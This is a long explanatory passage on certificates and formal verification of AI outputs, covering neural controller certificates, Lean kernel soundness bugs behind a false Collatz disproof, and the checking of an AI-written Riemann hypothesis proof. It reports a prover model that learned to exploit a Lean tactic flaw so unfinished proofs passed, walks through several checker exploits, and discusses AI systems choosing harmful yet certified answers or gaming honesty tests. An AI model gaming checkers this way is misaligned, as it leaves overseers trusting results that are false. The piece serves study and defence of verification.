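*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) extends the idea to machine learning, where an AI system would produce verifiable certificates along with its results. The best-developed cases are controllers, which are programs that steer a physical system. Control engineers have long used *Lyapunov functions* to certify that a system settles down and *barrier functions* to certify that it never enters a dangerous state. According to *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), older methods could find such functions only for systems with fairly simple equations and few variables. For other systems, a person had to supply the function.

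Suppose a simplified balancing robot leans x degrees from upright. At each step the lean grows by half unless a motor corrects it, so the next lean is 1.5x + u, where u is the motor's correction of at most one degree in either direction. Training has produced a small network that sets u = −x for leans of up to one degree and applies the full one-degree correction against any larger lean.

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from where it should be. It must be zero when the robot is upright and positive otherwise, and every step must reduce it. Let's try V(x) = |x|, the size of the lean:

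- If x is between 0 and 1, the next lean is 1.5x − x = 0.5x, so V halves.
- If x is above 1, the next lean is 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 2.
- Leans in the other direction behave in the same way.

The certificate therefore holds for every starting lean below two degrees. A robot that starts at 1.8 degrees moves to 1.7, 1.55, 1.325 and 0.9875, and then the lean halves at every step. The lean never exceeds its starting value, so the same function also proves that the robot stays safe if danger begins at two degrees. At exactly two degrees, the motor can only hold the robot still, and at any greater lean the robot falls. The proof covers infinitely many starting positions and makes no assumption about how the network was trained.

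Realistic controllers have more variables, and V is usually a second neural network. In the usual procedure, described by Zikelic (2025), a learning program proposes a controller and a certificate together, and a verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. Any counterexample goes back to the learning program, which tries again. In Liu's *Neural Lyapunov Control with Stability Guarantees*, the verifier is related to SAT solvers. Henzinger expects this combination of learning and verification to provide formal guarantees for systems such as robots and autopilots.

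V is trained to meet the same conditions that the verifier checks, as Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) explain in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. This is harmless if the verifier covers every state in the region, because V can then pass only by meeting the conditions everywhere. If the verifier tried only a sample of states, training might produce a V that met the conditions at those states and failed between them.

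Covering every state is difficult. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) reports that neural certificates are typically hard to learn and even harder to verify, although Giacobbe (2025), in *Neural certificates*, starts from the observation that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. Testing the robot's conditions for one lean takes only a subtraction, but verification is hard because a proof has to cover all leans, and with large networks there is no short algebra to do that. The verifier therefore becomes a complicated program and loses much of the simplicity that made LEDA's checkers easy to trust.

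### What TorchLean leaves unproved

One remedy is to have a proof assistant check the verifier's work. TorchLean does this in Lean, and its *Verification Certificates* describes the limits of the current checker. An external program, α,β-CROWN, divides the region of possible states into small boxes. For each box, it calculates a lower bound on a quantity that must stay above a threshold, and writes the results to a file.

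For the robot, the quantity could be the decrease in V in one step, with a threshold of zero. For lean angles x from 1 to 1.5 degrees, the decrease is 1 − 0.5x, so its lower bound is 0.25. Lean confirms that this box lies inside the stated region, that 0.25 is greater than 0 and that the entries in the file fit together, but not that 0.25 is the right bound. If someone declared a region that reached 3 degrees, and a bug produced the bound 0.25 for angles from 2.5 to 3 degrees, Lean would accept the file even though the robot falls over.

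TorchLean's documentation says that users still have to trust the external program for the bounds. It outlines a stronger version in which Lean would recompute them. It also lists no check that the boxes together cover the whole region. For the Pythagorean triples, Heule and colleagues included a separate proof that their million parts covered every case.

Even a complete proof would apply only to the equation 1.5x + u, and a robot that has a worn motor or is standing on a slope follows a different equation.

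### Certificates for other AI outputs

A certificate can also cover the result of training. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proposes that whoever pays for an expensive training run should produce a certificate that any user can check later, even without knowing how the data were distributed. The guarantee is statistical, so a model can do as well on average as promised and still get a particular case badly wrong.

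*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies certificates to individual decisions. In its scheme, *proof-carrying output*, an authority publishes an exact rule φ, and an AI system returns its answer y to an input x with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1. The scheme extends proof-carrying code, developed in the 1990s, in which a program from an unknown source comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

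Before acting on an answer, the user has independent software check the proof. The user then makes a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the answer, the proof and the version of the checker, and enters it with a timestamp in a ledger that nobody can alter. The proof stays hidden until an audit. The ledger stops people from later denying what they relied on, which matters in a dispute over who was at fault, but it doesn't make an answer any more correct.

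Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, the conduct of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. Their exclusions are large, covering free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule. A proof can show that a tax bill follows from the income on the form, but not that the taxpayer declared all their income. Like the certificate for the missing name, the proof depends on an input that somebody else has to vouch for.

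The 2024 programme thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government research agency ARIA, proposes a more ambitious use of certificates. Powerful AI systems, whose workings nobody understands, would do the hard work of searching for proofs, and simple checkers would accept or reject them. The proofs would cover the behaviour of physical systems under software control, such as a vehicle and its controller. The AI system that designed the controller would not need its own certificate.

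This is a sensible use of an untrusted system, because a bad proof would fail the check. But a vehicle has to be safe in every situation the mathematical model allows, and a claim about every situation may have no short certificate. Better AI may well find many of the proofs. It helps less with deciding whether the model describes real roads and whether the requirement captures what people mean by safety, because no checker can confirm either.

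### Tasks with and without checkable answers

What an AI system can certify depends mainly on whether someone has stated exactly what a right answer is.

| Task | Possible certificate | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Find a schedule that obeys given rules | The schedule itself | Whether the rules include everything that matters |
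| Show that no such schedule exists | A proof, possibly enormous | Whether the formula matches the rules |
| Write code to a formal specification | A proof about the code | Whether the specification is complete |
| Keep a robot upright | A Lyapunov function for a stated region | Whether the equations fit the robot |
| Advise a patient | None for the advice as a whole | Whether the advice is good |
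| Choose a research direction | None | Whether the choice is wise |
| Act for someone over several months | None for the conduct as a whole | Whether the conduct serves that person |

The bottom three tasks differ from the planarity test as it stood in 1993. Planarity had an exact definition, and LEDA's developers only needed to add certificates that mathematicians already knew how to find. Good advice has no such definition, since it depends on what the patient wants and fears, and two competent doctors may disagree about it. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have produced. Assuring conduct over several months also means covering situations that have not yet come up.

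People can still certify parts of these tasks. A checker can confirm the arithmetic behind a drug dose, and engineers can prove that an agent will never write to certain files. Such checks remove errors, but they also make the unchecked parts, such as the choice of drug, look more reliable than they are.

### Trusting the answer without trusting the producer

The requirement on W holds for every possible certificate, so the producer's quality doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter with the kernel of a proof assistant. McConnell and colleagues conclude that certifying programs resist tampering. If someone has altered the program and its answer still passes the check, the answer is correct. The owner can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

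This holds only if two conditions are met. The checker must work from its own copy of the input, because a sorting program could otherwise replace the original list with one that is easier to sort. The checker must also be correct, and real checkers have failed, as when two proof checkers accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

A certificate also lets the producer choose among answers when several are correct. A schedule can obey every rule and still give the same nurse all the worst shifts. Code can meet its specification and still leak secrets through timing, as processors vulnerable to Spectre did. This matters little if the producer is an ordinary program, because its bugs rarely lead it to the most harmful of the correct answers. An AI system with its own aims might choose those answers, and every certificate would still be valid. The remedy is a tighter specification or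 questions with only one right answer.

Certified answers also provide little evidence about the producer's other answers. This hardly matters while a checker tests every answer, but matters a great deal when the same system is used for a task without a checker.

Suppose two AI systems write proofs, one honest and one that would cheat whenever it could get away with it. A sound checker screens each proof before users see it, so users receive only valid proofs from either system. The number of rejected proofs may reflect each system's skill, but the dishonest system has good reason to submit valid proofs, since the checker rejects invalid ones. After ten thousand theorems, the two systems could have identical records. If users then ask both for advice on laboratory safety, those records will not help them decide which system to believe.

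## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two proof checkers accepted

We can trust a certificate without trusting its producer only if the checker is correct. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

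Kumar produced the disproof with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that a different programmer wrote in a different language. The disproof was invalid, and it passed because it exploited a bug in each checker.

### How Lean checks a proof

People usually write Lean proofs using *tactics*, commands such as "simplify this" or "try each case". The tactics build a *proof term*, one long expression in Lean's core language. Every expression in this language has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

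For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair (p, q), where p proves A and q proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns (q, p). If a faulty tactic built a function that returned the pair unchanged, the kernel would reject the proof because the function's result would prove "A and B" where the statement requires "B and A".

Lean also has a statement called False, which should have no proof. Every other statement follows from it, so anyone with a proof of False could prove both the Collatz conjecture and its opposite. A *soundness bug* is a mistake that makes a proof checker accept a proof of False.

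Lean also has a weak point outside its kernel. It lets authors run their own programs while it processes a file, and such a program can add a "theorem" that the kernel has never checked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. For malicious attempts, it recommends exporting the proof term to a file and rechecking it where the author's code cannot interfere. It describes this as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI". The exported file contains no programs, only definitions and proofs with everything spelled out. The file for n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, which is almost the definition of addition, has 572 lines.

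A program that rechecks such files is an *external checker*. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, from scratch in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker (Carneiro 2024, *Lean4Lean*). But Carneiro (2023) described it when announcing *Lean4Lean* as a "direct port" of the official kernel, which is written in C++. He had kept the original's optimisations so that it would run fast enough. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers against each other, warns in *Checker "lean4lean"* that the program probably shares some of the original's bugs.

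Carneiro said in 2023 that a full guarantee would need two theorems. One would show that everything the kernel accepts follows from Lean's logic, and the other that the logic is consistent. He worried more about the first, because a big program has a lot of room for trivial errors. Kumar's proof exploited an error of this kind.

### How one proof passed both checkers

The official kernel's bug was in how it handles definitions of new types. Suppose we define a family tree as a person together with a list of family trees. The new type then appears inside another type, "list of". In such cases, the kernel writes out a special type for lists of family trees and checks that type instead.

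Suppose a type called Box takes two settings, the type of its contents and a label, but stores only the contents. When someone defined a new kind of tree that contained a box of trees with the label L, the kernel wrote out a special type for these boxes that left out L. It checked only this special type, so it never checked whether L made sense.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught a nonsensical L. Only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could reach the bug.

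The other checker, nanoda, did examine L, but it had a different bug. A *projection* takes one part out of a structured value, such as the year out of a date. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof did not check that the value was of the right kind, so it would have accepted the year of a postal address. The Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the exploit, shows that L was a projection from a value of the wrong kind.

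| Checker | Did it examine L? | Could it tell that L was nonsense? |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, before the fix | No | Yes |
| nanoda, a week out of date | Yes | No |
| nanoda, up to date | Yes | Yes |

Two unrelated bugs are usually hard to combine, because a proof that exploits a bug in one checker contains an invalid step that the other checker must also accept for a different reason. The kernel's bug removed this difficulty. The kernel ignored L, so an attacker could fill that position with anything the second checker would wrongly accept. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the release that fixed the bug, therefore advises anyone who receives untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

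The third checker, lean4lean, could be fooled without a second bug because it had the same one as the official kernel. Carneiro had ported the kernel's handling of type definitions, which lacked the necessary check. Lean4lean was therefore as little help in catching the error as Nicely's second and third Pentiums, which had the same division flaw as his first.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs, which would explain why two were found so close together.

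The proof checkers accepted the disproof for longer than people did. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the disproof to help launch a company built around Candle, a formally verified checker he had co-written. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could find the cheat.

### A run of soundness bugs

Others had already been using AI to look for such bugs. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq, Lean, nanoda and lean4lean. Experts helped more with some of the four than with others, so the experiment cannot show which is the soundest.

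On 22 July, three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) treats the bug as less serious than it sounds, because the exploit needed a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways.

In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, all found with the company's internal models. The most intricate involved the kernel's memory. While checking proofs, the kernel repeatedly tests whether two expressions are equal, and it stores the results to save time. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it put all three in one group. That inference is valid, but the kernel's own test is incomplete and can confirm the first two equalities yet fail to confirm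 that a equals c. The same test could therefore fail at first and succeed later, after the kernel had compared a and c with b.

The kernel also consulted its groups only when two expressions had the same *hash*, a short number computed from an expression to make comparisons fast. Different expressions occasionally have the same hash, which is called a collision. The Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit whose expressions were chosen so that their hashes collided during one stage of the kernel's work but not the next.

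This mattered because the kernel processes a type definition in two stages. It first generates an induction principle for the type, then a rule for computing with that principle. The groups led it to treat a certain ingredient of the type as recursive in the first stage but not in the second. As a result, the principle expected four inputs but the rule supplied three, and the exploit used this mismatch to prove False. The kernel's inconsistency was enough to allow the proof, even though all the equalities were correct.

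The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent produced two exploits from this bug and that nanoda caught both. But nanoda did not catch Selsam's second bug, which concerned a rule that treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Because of this rule, Lean must stop people from taking data out of proofs. For example, we can prove "some number is even" with 2 or with 4. If we could get the number out of the proof, the rule would give 2 = 4. To enforce the restriction, the kernel tests whether an expression is a statement. When that test got stuck, the kernel treated the result as "no" and skipped the restriction.

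Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof, and no second bug was needed for this. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean rejects it, even though lean4lean is the port and nanoda is the independent program.

The third bug was in Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and deletes the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it went back to zero after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data and prove False.

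| Bug in the official kernel | Did nanoda share it? | Did lean4lean share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | No, but an old version had a bug that the same proof exploited | Yes |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | No | Unclear, but its current version rejects the exploit |
| Stuck test for statements | Yes | Probably not |
| Overflowing counter | No | Possibly, since Lean manages its memory too |

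The table gives limited support for using diverse checkers. Each bug was absent from at least one of the two external checkers, but nobody could have predicted which one from how independent each checker was. One reason may be that nanoda's developer had no separate specification to work from. Breitner (2026) noted when introducing the *Lean Kernel Arena* that there was little to use as a specification except the official kernel. Programmers who learn the rules from the same program can pick up the same mistakes without copying its code.

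Some problems were outside the kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found one while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The bug allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, and Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a function that cuts pieces out of text. Lean is not unusual in this, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz incident, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

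### Do AI systems cheat without being asked?

As far as anyone has shown, a person wanted to find a bug in all these cases. The harder question for assurance is whether a model asked for a proof would look for a bug instead.

The clearest evidence that it might comes from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted its proofs. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the model had exploited a flaw in a Lean 4.9.0 tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. When this tactic fails to complete a proof, Lean should warn that the proof contains a placeholder for the missing part. In certain circumstances the warning did not appear, and the unfinished proof compiled as if it were complete.

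This model produced the 44 compiled proofs in the earlier example, 19 of which an audit rejected. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested the model on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. They used a later version of Lean, in which the trick still worked, and inspected the assumptions behind every proof that compiled.

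| Method | Attempts per problem | Compiled | Rejected | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Writing whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of whole-proof attempts produced one more genuine solution and four more fake ones. The guided search chose where to look next by the number of successful compilations, so it also rewarded fakes, although Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search. The same audit found no fakes from two other models. DeepSeek's model also produced none on two sets of physics problems, perhaps because it lacked the subject knowledge to write the surrounding code that the trick needs.

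Nobody had asked the model to cheat, and it need not have understood what it was doing. Training rewarded any proof that compiled, including proofs that used the flaw.

De Moura says that AI systems sometimes try to cheat, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

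The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different behaviors. Breitner was discussing the worry that an agent would choose to attack the kernel to avoid the work of a real proof. DeepSeek's model had learned to rely on a faulty tactic, which is immediately visible in a list of the proof's assumptions. There is good evidence that training against a checker can teach a model to exploit it, but much less evidence that current agents look for kernel bugs on their own.

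It is harder to judge what happens inside the companies. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of the two writers wonders whether some of OpenAI's bugs first came up when a model cheated during training. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes them to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search.

### More checkers, and one with a proof

Fast patches fixed the individual bugs, and Lean's developers also added general defences. The kernel now checks that every induction principle it creates agrees with that principle's rule for computing. This check would have stopped the exploit based on colliding hashes, and it should also stop other exploits that produce the same mismatch.

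They also encouraged people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena had five in February 2026 and 36 by the end of November, in languages including Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. It tests whether each checker rejects 97 invalid proofs and accepts 150 valid ones.

Some of the 36 entries are the same program in two forms, so they don't provide 36 independent checks. One checker that does have its own code was written entirely by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a new language. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the checker accepted two of the invalid proofs.

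The developers began a project to simplify the rules that every checker must implement, which would leave less to get wrong. Breitner also wrote a tool that rebuilds complicated type definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt version follows the required rules. A checker that uses the tool can leave out most of the code in which the Collatz bug was found. The tool also caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

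Breitner thought the real solution was a *verified checker*, one with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this with lean4lean for years, but the proof was not finished. On 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix, Breitner asked Claude to help with a different approach. Like the certifying algorithms for graphs, the new checker would justify each answer individually instead of relying on one proof that covers every answer.

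The method translates every Lean expression into set theory. If the checker simplifies e to e′, it must also prove that the two stand for the same set. If it decides that e has type t, it must prove that the set for e is a member of the set for t. A bug in the checker would then lead to a failed proof, which a much smaller program could detect. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use.

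Breitner's next checker, *con-leche*, is verified. In the Arena's tests it gave no wrong verdicts and declined to judge 9 of the 247 proofs. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes of computing time, about half as long as the official kernel took. Mathematicians turned to it in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

The proof about con-leche is written in Lean, so it would give little assurance if only a faulty kernel had accepted it. Both nanoda and lean4lean accept the con-leche project, which is one of the Arena's valid test files. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a correctness proof written in Lean must assume something extra or cover only part of the logic.

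The proof is also limited to the checker's code and does not cover the system that runs it. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it relies on Lean's compiler and memory management, and the overflowing counter was a bug in the memory management. Running an unverified checker such as nanoda alongside con-leche still makes sense, because nanoda does not depend on Lean's memory management.

### When a search targets the checker

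The usual argument for using two different checkers works well against accidental faults. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about one in a trillion.

Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates doesn't work against someone who searches for a proof that both will accept, because the attacker needs only one, however rare such proofs are. If finding a usable bug takes a week per checker, finding one in each of two checkers takes about two weeks, plus the time to fit both bugs into one proof. The Collatz proof shows that fitting them together can be easy when one checker ignores part of its input, and the stuck test for statements shows that one bug may be enough. A second checker still adds work for the attacker, but far less than the multiplication suggests.

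Adding more checkers helps most when they differ in ways that make it hard for one false proof to exploit bugs in all of them. Checkers whose programmers all rely on the same language model may provide less of this benefit, because they may share the model's mistakes.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between its writers, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find. The proof could exploit a bug or misstate the theorem. Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to cheat. Max points out that companies have strong reasons to train models against Lean, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat.

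Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, expects people to catch cheating. An exploit of the kernel has to work inside an exported file that cannot run code, and programmers can examine that file however they like. For example, Lean reports an error if someone prints the strange definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and reloads it. Thomas worries more about exploits hidden in enormous proofs, since a language model can write a hundred million lines. The Collatz case supports his expectation, but Kumar was not trying to deceive anyone for long.

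A small kernel keeps most of its value under attack, because defenders can search it for bugs with the same models attackers use. A proof of False is an unmistakable sign of a bug, so a model can look for such a proof without human judgment. Once the developers have fixed the bug, they can recheck old proofs. The official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes, so a bug need not leave lasting doubt about the library.

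Other checks on AI systems may lack these advantages. Developers who train a model to pass an honesty test are also searching for something that passes a checker, but no output would reveal a flaw in the test the way a proof of False reveals a flaw in a proof checker. If the model learns to pass without being honest, the test records a success, and the developers may see no flaw to report or patch and no reason to check the result again.

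## The Riemann hypothesis proof that was accepted before anyone had read it

Less than four months after the Collatz incident, mathematicians accepted a far more important Lean proof that none of them had read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he made with the company's model Claude. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

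The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … This sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

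*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive but no paper. Volunteers counted 175,187 files in the archive, containing about 17 million lines with no comments and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran past 250,000 pages. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, although he rejected the cynical explanation of the timing.

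A journal editor would have had good reason to be wary of such a submission. But the checks did not require anyone to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, which makes this case the strongest precedent for relying on a machine result that people cannot follow. The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and the volunteers checked this one with that possibility in mind.

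### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

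The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What the formal statement says

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

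The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, along with the zeta function itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks on Alpöge's proof, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the definition, which Mathlib names `RiemannHypothesis`. It has five parts:

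- `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s".
- `riemannZeta s = 0` limits the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` leaves out the trivial zeros. Since n starts at 0, the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the one point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a function to return something everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a value at 1 too, and this condition stops that value from mattering.
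- `s.re = 1 / 2` states that the real part of s is one half. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, but a real part is a real number, so here Lean reads 1 / 2 as a half.

The definition behind `riemannZeta` must also be right. Loeffler and Stoll's project proved several known facts about it, including ζ(2) = π²/6 and the equation that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). If the definition were wrong, at least one of these proofs would probably have failed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says that Mathlib's maintainers had also checked the statement. It warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

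People with no stake in Alpöge's proof had therefore settled its statement in advance. Many AI proofs lack this advantage. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. He also counts about 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with some Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

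Buzzard's most interesting example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that they are right. If one of the groups on the list had a wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But the proof does not rule out an extra entry that does not belong on the list, because the theorem would still be true.

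### Compiling 17 million lines

The second question is mostly about computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He ran the code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, because an unknown program might delete his files.

By 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files without an error. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files involved were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a doctored copy of the library. Before the certification the next day, dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

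Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped with both the proof and the checking. Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. But the verdicts came from ordinary programs, several of which people had written before the proof existed, so nobody had to rely on Claude's word. Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint of the file and the commands for checking it, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that started from Alpöge's original archive and found no errors.

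### How a comparator matches two statements

A file can contain a valid proof of something called the Riemann hypothesis without proving the Riemann hypothesis. For example, its author could define a new `riemannZeta` that equals 1 everywhere. This function has no zeros, so any claim about all of its zeros is true, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of a theorem that looks exactly like the real one.

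Lean's *comparator* is a program that catches such substitutions. As its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, explains, it works with two files. The *challenge* comes from whoever wants the proof. It contains the statement with a placeholder where the proof should be, and it imports only trusted libraries. The *solution* contains the same theorem with a proof. The comparator then takes four steps:

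1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It looks up every definition used in the challenge's statement, then every definition that those use, and so on down to the basics. The solution must have identical definitions throughout.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the solution to the kernel.

The fake zeta function would fail at the second step because `riemannZeta` refers to Mathlib's definition in the challenge but to the number 1 in the solution.

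For Alpöge's proof, volunteers wrote a challenge with five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of its generalisation to related functions. The exported challenge takes up 351 megabytes and the solution 62 gigabytes. The comparator and a separate program built into con-leche both confirmed that the statements matched.

Sutherland's log shows that the five theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one allows related objects to count as equal. If the author had filled any gap with a placeholder, it would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

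### Several kernels, one unfinished run

The bugs found over the summer made the fourth question more pressing. Sutherland's log gives these results for the day of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Every compiled file | Accepted | About 18:17 |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
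| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Every compiled file | Accepted | About 21:55 |
| Official kernel | The exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running |

Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict on the proof because it did not support one of the type definitions. The communities also list con-ron among the checkers that accepted the proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-ron as a translation of con-leche into Rust, made so that a bug in Lean's own compiler would be unlikely to affect both.

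The communities certified the proof before the slowest check had finished. Maier reports that the official kernel was still checking the exported proof on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard had said he was waiting for the full comparator run. The risk was small because the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other checkers had accepted the export.

A shorter proof soon made the question less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran the comparator on it with six kernels, and after five hours all six had accepted it.

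### Two files out of 175,187

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, identifies two files as containing the whole claim. One defines the generalised statements, and the other proves all five theorems by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. To know what Alpöge had proved, people needed to read only these two files and the Mathlib definitions they use.

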